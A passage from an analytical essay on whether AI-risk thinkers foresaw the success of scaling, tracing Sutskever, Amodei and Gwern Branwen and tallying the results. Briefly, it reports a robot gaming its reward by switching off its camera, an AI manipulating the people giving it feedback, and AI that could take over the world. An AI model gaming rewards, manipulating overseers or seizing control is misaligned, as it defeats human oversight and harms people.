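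Sutskever's criticism of the experts offers some support for the claim about foresight. If researchers ignore safety because they don't believe AGI will arrive, those who do believe it should be more likely both to bet on it and to worry about it. But then the worry would result from confidence in the technology and would not improve anyone's forecasts. Sutskever was confident at least five years before he showed any clear sign of worry.

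### His later doubts about scaling

In April 2023 Sutskever told an audience at Stanford that progress would depend less on scaling than it had between GPT-1 and GPT-3. He went further in the 2025 interview with Patel, where he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to research now that the computers were so big. He did not think that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

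His main reason was that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. More practice of the same kind will not make a model like the second student. He thought a system that could learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

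According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This makes his view hard to test. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so current methods were still improving a year after the interview, but he had never said that they would stop so soon. He also has a commercial reason to think that ideas matter more than size. His company had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that new ideas need less computation than people suppose, since AlexNet used two graphics processors and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

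He still deserves credit for his earlier bets. His doubts in 2025 don't make him a sceptic about scale in 2012, just as his worry in 2023 doesn't make him a risk thinker in 2012. In court in 2026 he still compared the effect of more computation at OpenAI to the difference between an ant and a cat. He can fairly be called a "scaling pioneer" because he helped show, first with images and then with text, that larger networks could do what smaller ones could not. The term is misleading if it suggests that he thought size alone would produce general intelligence, because he said in 2017, before GPT-3, and again in 2025, after it, that important ideas were missing.

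## Dario Amodei: a safety interest that came before the scaling bet

In October 2013, a year before his first job in machine learning, Amodei spent much of a day arguing with MIRI's staff about how a powerful AI could go wrong. By then, Sutskever had helped build AlexNet but had shown no known sign of worry about AI risk. Because Amodei's interest in risk came before his work on scaling, he is a better example than Sutskever for anyone who wants to credit the risk community with foresight about scaling.

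### The October 2013 conversation

MIRI introduced its three guests as "additional members of the effective altruism community". They were Amodei, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute.

Amodei had not joined that community because of AI. He found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. Two years later, as a graduate student at Princeton, he explained in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* why he had given $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves vaccine delivery to children in poor countries. He estimated that a tuberculosis charity was two to three times as cost-effective on paper, but he chose VillageReach because its work involved few steps and it checked most of them. The post does not mention AI, so his early ties to effective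 altruism are not evidence that he worried about it.

At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky argued that engineers have to design an AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei pointed to image classifiers. Nobody had built them with safety in mind or could see exactly what they were doing inside, but he doubted that an AI containing one would necessarily be dangerous, since the rest of the AI could learn the limits of that part. He asked the others to suppose that someone, probably Google, "maybe within 10 or 20 years", built a system that could see as well as the human visual cortex and sold it for flying planes and steering robots. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put that system into a safe AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to, as long as it only learned about the world and did not choose actions.

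That guess was the closest Amodei came that day to forecasting AI's progress, and it was only the premise of a thought experiment. It implies a date between 2023 and 2033. By early 2015, networks made slightly fewer mistakes than a trained person on ImageNet's labels, though labeling images is a much narrower skill than steering a plane. Nothing else Amodei said suggests that he expected larger networks to bring rapid progress. When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had lost out, Steinhardt corrected him and called them "the hottest thing around". Amodei, who had already said that Steinhardt knew the field better than he did, did not comment.

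Amodei accepted more of MIRI's case than his complaints about its strategy might suggest. In the transcript Open Philanthropy published, he agreed that there could be a paperclip maximiser, MIRI's standard example of a machine with a single goal, which would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. He also thought it dangerous for an AI to make plans that depended on how people would react to what it told them. But he suspected that many machines capable of ending the world would first fail because they misunderstood how it works, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can work without being safe, even though a safe AI has to work.

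They also disagreed about AI that only answers questions. Amodei found it plausible that such a system could weigh alternatives internally and do nothing except print the result. Yudkowsky thought people might eventually build an AI with no goals of its own, but that it would take 50 more years of work than a safe AI with goals. Amodei came to think the "linchpin" of the debate was how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning transparent. He was evidently still concerned about transparency in April 2025, when he published the post *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

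One of his expectations from that day has turned out badly. He said he had suggested that people would take the danger seriously once they agreed AI was imminent. But in 2026 he told Patel that nothing in the previous three years had surprised him more than the public's failure to recognise how close very powerful AI was.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei had encountered the risk community's ideas long before 2013. He told Patel in 2023 that in about 2005 he had read some of Yudkowsky's early writing and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted human-level machines from the growth of computing power. Such AI seemed far away to him until 2012, when he saw from AlexNet that the technology was starting to work.

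Amodei wanted AI to succeed partly because it could help medical research. According to a Big Technology profile (2025), his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment had raised the chance of surviving it from 50 to 95 per cent. Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology. At Stanford he studied proteins in and around tumours and came to think the problems were "beyond human scale", needing hundreds or thousands of researchers. He hoped AI could do the work of those researchers.

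In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where the computer scientist Andrew Ng had $100 million to spend on AI. The team had plenty of data and graphics cards, and its task was to build the best speech recogniser it could. Amodei knew little about the field and tried the easiest experiments, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and giving it new data instead of repeating the old. Each time he saw the same steady improvement. He told Patel that this was "almost like beginner's luck", because an academic researcher would have been under pressure to invent something clever instead.

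Some of this evidence was published at the time. *Deep Speech 2*, which Amodei and his Baidu colleagues released in December 2015, more than four years before GPT-3, reported that errors fell by about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in training data. It shows that he knew about smooth scaling in speech. He says he believed no more than that at the time, and assumed that the pattern held only for speech or for a narrow class of networks.

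Amodei says Sutskever persuaded him otherwise. They met shortly before OpenAI was founded, and one of the first things Sutskever told him was that "the models, they just want to learn". He took this to mean that a network will keep improving at any task if researchers give it good data and enough capacity and avoid numerical mistakes in training. Over the next two years he saw the same pattern in the video game Dota 2 and in robotics. He decided that robotics, which many people thought was a counterexample, only lacked data.

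Amodei therefore got the idea that scaling was general from Sutskever, a mainstream researcher with no known ties to the risk community. Sutskever was less certain than his remark suggests, since he told Musk in February 2016 that OpenAI lacked key ideas. Amodei may have read more into the remark than Sutskever intended.

### The "Big Blob of Compute" document

Amodei says he wrote down his general view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its thesis was that clever new techniques matter very little. He thinks he listed seven things that do matter:

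1. the amount of raw computation
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that still works at very large scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network from growing or shrinking until training fails

This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, stated about three years before GPT-3. Amodei had in mind not only language but also robotics and the kind of trial-and-error training that produced DeepMind's Go programs. He says such training has since scaled just as text prediction did.

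The list as Amodei recalled it does not include the design of the network. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Amodei told Patel in 2023 that older designs would have scaled at a different rate because they could not look far back in a text. Only the document's original wording could show whether it left out design, and with it an invention that GPT-3 depended on, or counted design under another heading, in which case the list may be broad enough to fit almost any result.

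No published text of the document is known. Amodei's website lists two essays and two shorter posts, the earliest from October 2024, but not the document. Its date is also uncertain. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant that colleagues were already working on GPT-1. Either date is early enough to count as foresight about GPT-3. More importantly, without the text, outsiders cannot check what he predicted, how confident he was or what he got wrong. Former colleagues could help, since Big Technology reports that he circulated long documents at OpenAI. His public statements from the time would be better evidence than anyone's memory. They include his 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the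 world*.

Amodei also seems to have been less sure than the document's title suggests. In the 2026 interview he said that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019", it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought it much more likely than anyone else did. This is hard to reconcile with a view formed between 2014 and 2017, unless he was talking about two different claims. He could have been confident by 2017 that larger networks would keep improving, and still have given only even odds in 2019 that the improvement would lead to human-level AI. This reading is more natural because he went on to give a 90 per cent chance that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years.

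A forecaster who gave even odds can still deserve a lot of credit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that most researchers in 2019 gave scaling a 5 per cent chance of producing human-level AI. If it does, Amodei's 50 per cent will have been ten times their estimate. A forecast of 90 per cent would have been 18 times their estimate, which is less than double Amodei's ratio. His doubt therefore takes away little of his credit, and the lack of a record from the time takes away more, because his figure is also a recollection from seven years later.

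### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Like Gwern, Amodei thought that a model would have to understand people to predict text well. He gave Patel the example of a story in which Mary puts something in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away. To continue the story correctly, a model has to keep track of what Mary believes. He held this view only in the abstract until his colleague Alec Radford built GPT-1. It could learn other tasks after a little extra training, which led Amodei to conclude that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere".

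GPT-1 had learned mostly from fiction and handled other kinds of text poorly. For GPT-2, the team collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model became more versatile. Amodei remembers giving it a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression, which nobody had trained it to do.

OpenAI then put him in charge of GPT-3 and gave the project 50 to 60 per cent of the company's computing power. Big Technology puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars, several times Gwern's estimate for the training alone. He made this large, well-documented bet on scaling before anyone knew the result. The money was OpenAI's, but he would have had to answer for wasting half of the company's computing power.

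His predictions were less reliable after the bet had paid off. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 had already learned much of the essence of language, and that adding reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be more efficient than making the model even larger. He told Patel that he "was not prescient" about this and that scaling continued to help more than he had expected.

### Safety work from Google to Anthropic

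After Baidu, Amodei spent ten months at Google Brain. Big Technology says he became interested in safety there, which would mean he discovered scaling in speech recognition first. But the 2013 transcript shows he was already thinking about safety before he joined Baidu. He had no known safety research until Google, so whether safety came first depends on whether talking about the problem counts.

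He wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Steinhardt, Olah, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and two others. It describes five ways a machine can cause accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, try something dangerous while exploring, or fail in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. People might be unable to check its work often enough. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might also cheat by switching off its own camera.

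That last example is a mild version of the smile-maximising machine that Amodei had found implausible in 2013. In both cases the designers reward a sign of what they want, and the machine produces the sign without the thing itself. By 2016 he thought the problem deserved research, though he and his co-authors deliberately avoided relying on stories about superintelligence. They wanted machine learning researchers to work on the problems, so they used examples those researchers could test, such as a cleaning robot.

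In 2013 he had also suggested that an AI might stay close to human values by explaining its output and getting feedback from people. Yudkowsky objected that, under proposals of this kind, the AI would manipulate the people giving feedback. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano, Legg and three others published a method in which people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and the program learned which behaviour they preferred. This method became the basis for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

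Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. Tech Brew calls him OpenAI's former safety lead and mentions more than 200 pages of notes that he took there, some of them about the company's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker account in which Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, which he thought made the promise worthless. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman does not remember this.

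In December 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela, Olah, Jack Clark and a handful of others to found Anthropic. They planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that rivals would feel pressure to copy, and publish most of what they learned. Clark recalls that they had spent half their time at OpenAI trying to persuade other people of their views. Some colleagues there thought Amodei was using safety to gain control of the company. Anthropic was also a bet on scaling. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark told Big Technology. By then outsiders could see that path too, because of GPT-3, so the company's founding is little further evidence of his foresight.

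### Effective altruism and the membership rules

The strongest dated evidence of Amodei's ties to the risk community is a grant disclosure. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, gave OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain influence over its safety work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) discloses that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also says that Open Philanthropy's high opinion of OpenAI rested largely on its technical advisers' views.

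Dario Amodei had ties to effective altruism in 2017, but Anthropic's leaders have since played down the connection. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Dario's description of himself on his website does not use the term. Yet Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that he has signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10 per cent of his income, and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. The company may have had commercial reasons to keep its distance, particularly after the fall of Bankman-Fried, who had put a reported $500 million of FTX's money into it.

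| Rule | October 2013 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Not shown; he took the arguments seriously but gave no probability | Probable, judging by his work |
| Work | No known evidence | Yes, including *Concrete Problems* |
| Ties | Arguably; he attended the MIRI meeting and often discussed its strategy with Karnofsky | Yes, as an adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Self-description | No known evidence | Probable, through his role in safety research |
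| Recognition | As an effective altruist | Yes |
| Mainstream researcher as well? | No, he was a biophysicist | Yes |

Amodei's later statements show that he meets the belief rule, but not that he met it earlier. In May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* reports that he sees a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation, which could include disasters short of extinction. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But he objects to being called a "doomer", and told Big Technology that his father's death had taught him the harm of slow progress.

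GPT-3 should count for both groups, since Amodei had done years of safety work and was an established machine learning researcher by the time he led the project. The Baidu discovery is harder to assign because, when he made it, he had spoken at length with MIRI but met none of the stricter rules, and he had only just entered machine learning.

### Whether worry made him right

Amodei's own account gives little support to the claim that being a risk thinker before GPT-3 helped him foresee it. When Patel asked why he had extrapolated from speech to everything else when so few others did, he said "I genuinely don't know". He mentioned the experiments he had repeated across many tasks, but not concern about risk, and thought that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random". Yudkowsky's writing had been available to him since 2005 and had left him thinking that AI was far off.

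Greg Diamos, a Baidu colleague who had recommended hiring Amodei, saw the same curves and calls them the most significant discovery he has seen in his life. In December 2017, two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, he and others at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which found similar curves in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Diamos has no known connection to the risk community, which suggests that researchers could find the pattern without worrying about where it led.

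Clark thinks instead that Amodei's confidence in scaling led to his concern about safety. He told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes it will become as smart as a person can't help being concerned about safety. Amodei's remarks to Patel suggest why. He said that predicting text teaches a model facts about the world, but nothing in the task determines what the model should value. On that view, scaling makes a model more capable without making it better disposed towards people, so someone with more confidence in scaling has more reason to worry.

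Concern about safety may still have affected what he chose to build. Human feedback works better on a language model that can already give sensible answers, so a safety researcher had his own reason to want larger models. Through the risk community, he also had colleagues who discussed human-level AI as a practical matter when most researchers avoided the subject. Either could help explain why he was willing to use half of OpenAI's computing power on one model. But he expected the model to work because of the curves he had first seen in speech recognition.

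## Gwern Branwen: an essay written after GPT-3 by a member of the risk community

Gwern wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis" after reading GPT-3's results, whereas Amodei had committed more than half of OpenAI's computing power to the model before anyone knew how well it would work. Of the four men, Gwern has the closest ties to the AI risk community but the weakest claim to have predicted that scaling would work. His essay is evidence of the community's foresight only if it predicted something those results had not already shown.

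### What he wrote in 2020 and what he added later

The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020, and the essay began as an item in that month's newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020). Gwern later gave it its own page and kept editing it. He mentions in the opening summary that people were trying GPT-3 through OpenAI's limited public access, so he wrote that part after access opened in the summer. He writes in a passage about rival laboratories that a quarter of a year had passed, which dates it to about late August. He updated his count of rival models on 26 October and added a footnote in December. In an appendix on whether text predictors can become agents, he cites SayCan, a robot-control system from 2022, and one bracketed note dates from October 2025.

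Most of the argument therefore dates from 2020, but he wrote some of it several months after the date in the title. That matters for his remarks about other companies, because by August he had seen how they were responding.

### From memorising to rules

Even Gwern doubted the argument that a good enough predictor of text would have to be intelligent, and he listed ways it could fail in practice. The world might not contain enough text for a network to learn logic from the rare passages that depend on it. The network might keep storing facts without ever learning to reason, or its design might be unable to represent abstractions.

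To answer these doubts, he had to explain why a real network would learn general rules when shallow tricks are easier. He suggested that a large network contains a huge number of smaller models, each making the prediction in a different way. Models that memorise examples or pick up on superficial features learn fastest, so they dominate early in training. If there is little data or training is short, they still dominate when training ends.

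More data changes which models do best. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit ones. A model that memorises sums needs an ever larger table as the numbers get longer, while one that has learned how to add can keep using the same procedure. At some point the procedure becomes the more efficient way to predict the text, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern explained GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt in the same way. When a network is trained on thousands of slightly different tasks, learning how to pick up a new task is more efficient than learning each one separately.

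He had some evidence from video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually and got worse at others, but programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Still, he called these questions "heavily debated" and offered his account as a suggestion. His account also explains failure too easily, because without a stated size at which the ability should appear, any disappointing model can be explained the way Gwern explained GPT-2, which he wrote had apparently been too small, or trained too little, to learn in this way.

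### Why he expected other laboratories to hold back

Gwern thought other companies lacked the conviction to scale up, not the money. He estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost about 1 per cent of what the Manhattan Project had. He believed Google Brain cared too much about products such as Google Translate, DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis, and Facebook's laboratory was not interested. To catch up with OpenAI, their researchers would have to admit that much of their clever work had been unnecessary.

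He was harsher about experts' comments on AI risk, which he called "meaningless". He argued that the experts had no model of how AI progressed, had learned nothing from their failed predictions, and would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Ngo made a more polite version of this argument three years later.

### Sixteen years of doubt

Gwern does not include himself among the people he credits with being right. He gave a fuller history of his views in a 2024 conversation with Patel, which he published as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. In the mid-2000s he read Moravec and Kurzweil, who argued that enough computing power would lead people to the right design for a neural network. He thought this was magical thinking, because algorithms seemed to need deep mathematical insight. From about 2005 to 2010 he expected human-level AI well after 2050.

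AlexNet impressed Gwern, but he wondered whether it was an isolated success. Over the next few years, he saw networks, datasets and the number of graphics cards keep growing, and researchers keep finding new uses for the same kind of network. His expected date for AGI moved about two years earlier every year. At that rate, an estimate of 2052 when AlexNet appeared would have become 2028 by the time of the interview, and 2028 is the date Gwern then used for planning. The change was not steady, however, and after AlphaGo he thought he had become too optimistic, because training by reward was not working outside games.

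GPT-2 made Gwern wonder whether he was living in the world that Moravec and Legg had described. He says he then treated GPT-3 as "the crucial test", since the paper should have been unimpressive if scaling was bogus. This is a good test, but the only evidence that he set it beforehand is his recollection four years later. That recollection is also somewhat at odds with his 2020 essay, where he admits he had thought the curves were already starting to bend. Someone who expects a theory to fail and changes his mind when it passes has learned from the result but did not predict it.

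### Scoring the forward claims

The essay does contain claims about what would happen next, and several of them can be scored.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Models 100 to 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 are worth building and will keep improving | Right about the improvement, though he named few abilities and gave no date |
| WinoGrande, a test of common sense, will fall to models of ten trillion parameters or fewer | Close by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent against about 94 for people; OpenAI has not published its size |
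| Few organisations will change their approach, and an arms race is unlikely | Wrong |
| Computation will reach the level needed to match human text prediction in 2027, if it keeps doubling every 3.4 months | The condition failed |

He deserves credit for the first claim, because well-informed people disagreed with it at the time. The claim is also vague. When he asked himself what larger models would learn, he answered "I don't know". In December he complained that almost no researcher would go on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do, though he hadn't done so himself except on WinoGrande and similar tests.

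The 2027 date comes from a footnote in which he set out to extrapolate "irresponsibly". He guessed that GPT-3's error of 1.73 was about twice that of a human reader, and asked how many times more computation, m, it would take to reach 0.86:

2.57 × (3,640 × m)^(−0.048) = 0.86, which gives m ≈ 2,200,000.

But he had taken the factor of two from a different measure, perplexity, which equals e^L for a model with error L. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0, or 1.92 with examples in the prompt, and OpenAI had put the human figure at 1 to 2 without giving a source. Halving the perplexity lowers the error by ln 2, or 0.69, to 1.04, which makes m only about 40,000. Either way, the calculation extends the curve far past the point where its discoverers expected it to fail.

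The date depends even more on the speed of growth. If computation doubles every 3.4 months, it grows 2.2 million-fold in about six years. At the rates Burden et al. give, the same growth takes ten years (doubling every 5.7 months, as in the early 2010s) or more than seventeen (every 9.9 months, as after 2015). Gwern expected the fast trend to break down, and thought results like this were a good reason to expect that. He also used the falling cost of training to estimate a second date, 2038, when such a model would cost about $1 billion. So he did not really forecast 2027, and should get neither credit nor blame for it. In any case, models had solved famous open problems in mathematics by 2026, though no one had shown that they predict ordinary text as well as people do.

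His clearest failure was in predicting what companies would do. In the body of the essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people calmly discussed models a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics as well as text. In a note from October 2025 he answered, "Roughly, yes," but the summary still describes this as unlikely. DeepMind had announced Gopher by December 2021, and by May 2022 Gwern himself was writing that Google Brain and DeepMind were prioritizing scaling. This is evidence against the possible defense that the race started with ChatGPT, two and a half years after GPT-3. Forecasting danger from AI requires predicting both what networks will do and what their owners will do, and Gwern was right only about the networks.

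### The predictions of 2022

He made predictions again in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary. This text is a fairer test of his foresight than the earlier essay, which was explaining a surprise. He has since added bracketed notes grading some of the predictions.

Gwern predicted that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later, and its rivals hurried to follow. Gwern calls this his "most important wrong prediction", but says he does not feel bad about it because nobody can predict such moments. He had also predicted at least one surprise, and in his note he says ChatGPT was it. He therefore counts the same event as both an excusable miss and a hit. A prediction that something unexpected will happen deserves no credit, because it is almost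 certain to come true.

Other predictions did better. He expected someone to generate music with AI eventually, and the companies Suno and Udio did. He thought neural networks would take over analyzing tables of data, where older methods had lasted longest, and he grades this as largely true. He also suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance. That suggestion looks very good after the proofs of 2026, although he introduced it with "Perhaps math?" and gave no date. He says his expectation that very large vision models would stop being fooled by slightly altered images remains unproven.

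He left some predictions ungraded, including one that self-driving cars would make no major progress. Yet in August 2023, California regulators allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Authors tend to grade their own work leniently, so it is to his credit that he links to a third-party evaluation dated 4 October 2024. He gave no probabilities, however, so no one can tell how well calibrated he was.

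### His place in the risk community

Gwern passes the test of ties easily. An early comment under his name explains why he had voted for the name LessWrong.com, so he was involved when the forum was new, and he was still commenting there often in 2025. He also did more for MIRI in 2012 and 2013 than a line in a list of clients suggests. In a footnote to his biography, he describes himself as a research assistant who read up on subjects for his boss. One of his first jobs was to find citations for *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of MIRI, and to comment on drafts. He also made notes on software with which MIRI could monitor "freelancers such as myself", which implies that it paid him, though he does not say how much.

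In 2012 he also worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the same community, and in 2015 he visited Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He lists his disagreements with MIRI and LessWrong at some length. They concern quantum mechanics, the everyday value of studying cognitive biases, and donations to have a young woman's body frozen, not whether AI is dangerous.

He meets the work rule on a fairly generous reading. Much of his work for MIRI, such as estimating the future cost of sequencing a genome, had little direct connection with catastrophe. But the paper on an intelligence explosion dealt with the central worry, and in 2016 he published an essay arguing that building AI only to answer questions would not keep people safe, because systems that act are more useful and builders would be drawn towards them.

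The belief rule is harder to settle. Gwern is not known to have given a probability of catastrophe or ranked AI among the greatest dangers before May 2020. His dismissal of the experts' reassurances shows that he took the risk seriously, and he told Patel that he had followed Legg's blog as part of an interest in "transhumanism and LessWrong and AI risk". That is close to a self-description, but he said it in 2024. Even so, few people would dispute that he was an AI risk thinker by 2020, which cannot be said of Sutskever.

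Branwen has never held a post in machine learning. He calls himself a freelance writer and researcher, and he trained image generators at home on a workstation with two graphics cards. In the newsletter that contained the first version of the essay, he also announced a dataset of 855,880 anime illustrations for others to train on. This work gave him practical knowledge that most commentators lacked, but he was not part of the mainstream field, so any credit he earns goes only to the risk community.

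The risk community helped Branwen by leading him to Legg's forecasts, so he had the idea of scaling in mind long before GPT-3 and could recognise the evidence when it came. But he was an active member for years while he still doubted the idea.

### Credit for speaking up

His admirers can answer that the essay's date matters less than how people reacted to GPT-3. The results were public in the summer of 2020, but most people who read them drew the wrong conclusion. Gwern told Patel that he wrote the essay because he was angry at people on Twitter who said GPT-3 showed how badly scaling worked, since it did not even set records on many tests. He recalls that within half a year the GPT-3 paper had won a prize and researchers were saying they had expected it all along.

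This is a reasonable argument for some credit. Unlike Amodei and Sutskever, Gwern had no inside information. He read the same paper as his critics and understood it better. Good judgement about public evidence is useful and probably more common than the ability to predict a result years ahead, so a group can be tested on it more often.

But some of those critics were on LessWrong too. nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic GPT-2 user who had written a lot about such models, posted "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" there in late May and called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". He described the design accurately but missed what the extra size had done. A later post on the forum, *larger language models may disappoint you*, named Gwern among those who thought such models would lead to AGI. It predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, that they would remain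 weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of them. Developers have since added other kinds of training to plain text prediction, which partly excuses the post, but it was much further from the truth than Gwern was. If the risk community takes credit for his essay, it also has to count these posts as misses.

Gwern also risked less by saying these things in June 2020 than a researcher would have, especially a young academic. He told Patel that anonymity protects him from retaliation, and he had no employer or grant committee to offend.

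For someone worried about AI, persuading people is a mixed achievement, and a different one from predicting correctly. Patel says that Gwern has deeply influenced the people building AGI. In 2025, a reader replying to Gwern on LessWrong remembered the essay as "extremely scary" and thought it was good that it had been. But the essay also argued that each of OpenAI's rivals had lacked only a few million dollars and some conviction. If they acted on that argument, the essay helped to bring about the race that Gwern had thought unlikely.

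## How the tally changes with each choice

In his essay explaining GPT-3, Gwern writes that in 2010 no one except "a few diehard connectionists" such as Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei would have predicted that deep learning would wipe out rival methods within ten years, and that networks would grow to 175 billion parameters and pick up new abilities along the way. Connectionists think that intelligence comes from large numbers of simple, connected units. Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose laboratory built DanNet, an image-recognition network, shortly before AlexNet.

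Gwern picked the five for their views on neural networks, not for worrying about catastrophe, and his "such as" marks them as examples. His list is still the best place to start because he wrote it three years before Ngo's claim about foresight.

### Whether all five were right

Gwern's question is about people who foresaw the 2010s from their beginning. Amodei doesn't fit it because he had not yet worked on AI in 2010, but he does belong on a list of people who foresaw GPT-3.

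Moravec's place depends on how one reads his forecast. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected supercomputers to match a human brain by about 2010 and personal computers to do so about twenty years later. Yudkowsky has treated 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, which would make the forecast clearly wrong. Other readers cite a heading in the book that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and Moravec's argument that progress depends on the computers ordinary researchers can afford. This second reading fits his 1998 forecast better.

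Neither Moravec nor Schmidhuber counts as an AI risk thinker, although the wording of the belief rule could include them. The rule is meant for people who would regard a machine takeover as a catastrophe, but it covers anyone who expects machines to take control from humanity, and some AI pioneers expect this and welcome it. Gwern has named Schmidhuber and Kurzweil among them, and the title of Moravec's book presents intelligent machines as humanity's children. A scorer who applied the rule literally could count all five men as worried, even though Moravec and Schmidhuber looked forward to the outcome the other three feared.

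### The share of hits

The share of hits is the fraction of all correct forecasts and bets that were made by risk thinkers. If each of the five men on Gwern's list counts as one hit, moving one of them in or out of the risk group changes the share by 20 percentage points. The share is 60 per cent if Legg, Sutskever and Amodei are all risk thinkers, and zero if none of them is.

The result under each membership rule also depends on the date as of which each person is judged. Legg has one relevant date, December 2009. A scorer can judge Sutskever as of 2012, when he helped build AlexNet, or as of his work on GPT-3. Amodei's options are the time he noticed scaling at Baidu and the time he led the GPT-3 project. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure comes from a strict reading of the evidence and the higher one from a generous reading.

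| Rule | Evidence from any time | Evidence from before the later bets (GPT-3) | Evidence from before the earlier bets (AlexNet, Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 or 3 of 5 (40–60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Work | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 or 2 of 5 (20–40%) | 0 or 1 of 5 (0–20%) |
| Ties | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 or 2 of 5 (20–40%) |
| Self-description | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 or 2 of 5 (20–40%) | 0 or 1 of 5 (0–20%) |
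| Recognition | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The tally changes least across dates when the test is ties to the risk community, because Sutskever has no known ties at any date and the other two men formed theirs early. It varies most when the test is recognition. Informed people now describe all three as worried about AI, but only Amodei is known to have had that reputation before his bet, and only in the case of GPT-3.

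When the tally takes dates into account, risk thinkers are a majority in only one cell of the table, and only if Sutskever's 2017 emails are enough to show that he feared a catastrophe. This result fits Ngo's wording better than it fits looser versions of the claim. He wrote that many of the people who predicted fast progress also predicted existential risk, and two out of five is arguably many, though not most.

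The table also treats all hits as equal, even though Legg forecast a date, Sutskever bet on large networks for images, and only Amodei of the three seems to have held something close to the strong scaling hypothesis before GPT-3. If only bets made before AlexNet's success count, none came from someone known to be worried about AI at the time. If only belief in the strong hypothesis counts, the risk community's credit depends on an unpublished document by Amodei.

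### Adding Gwern and other early believers

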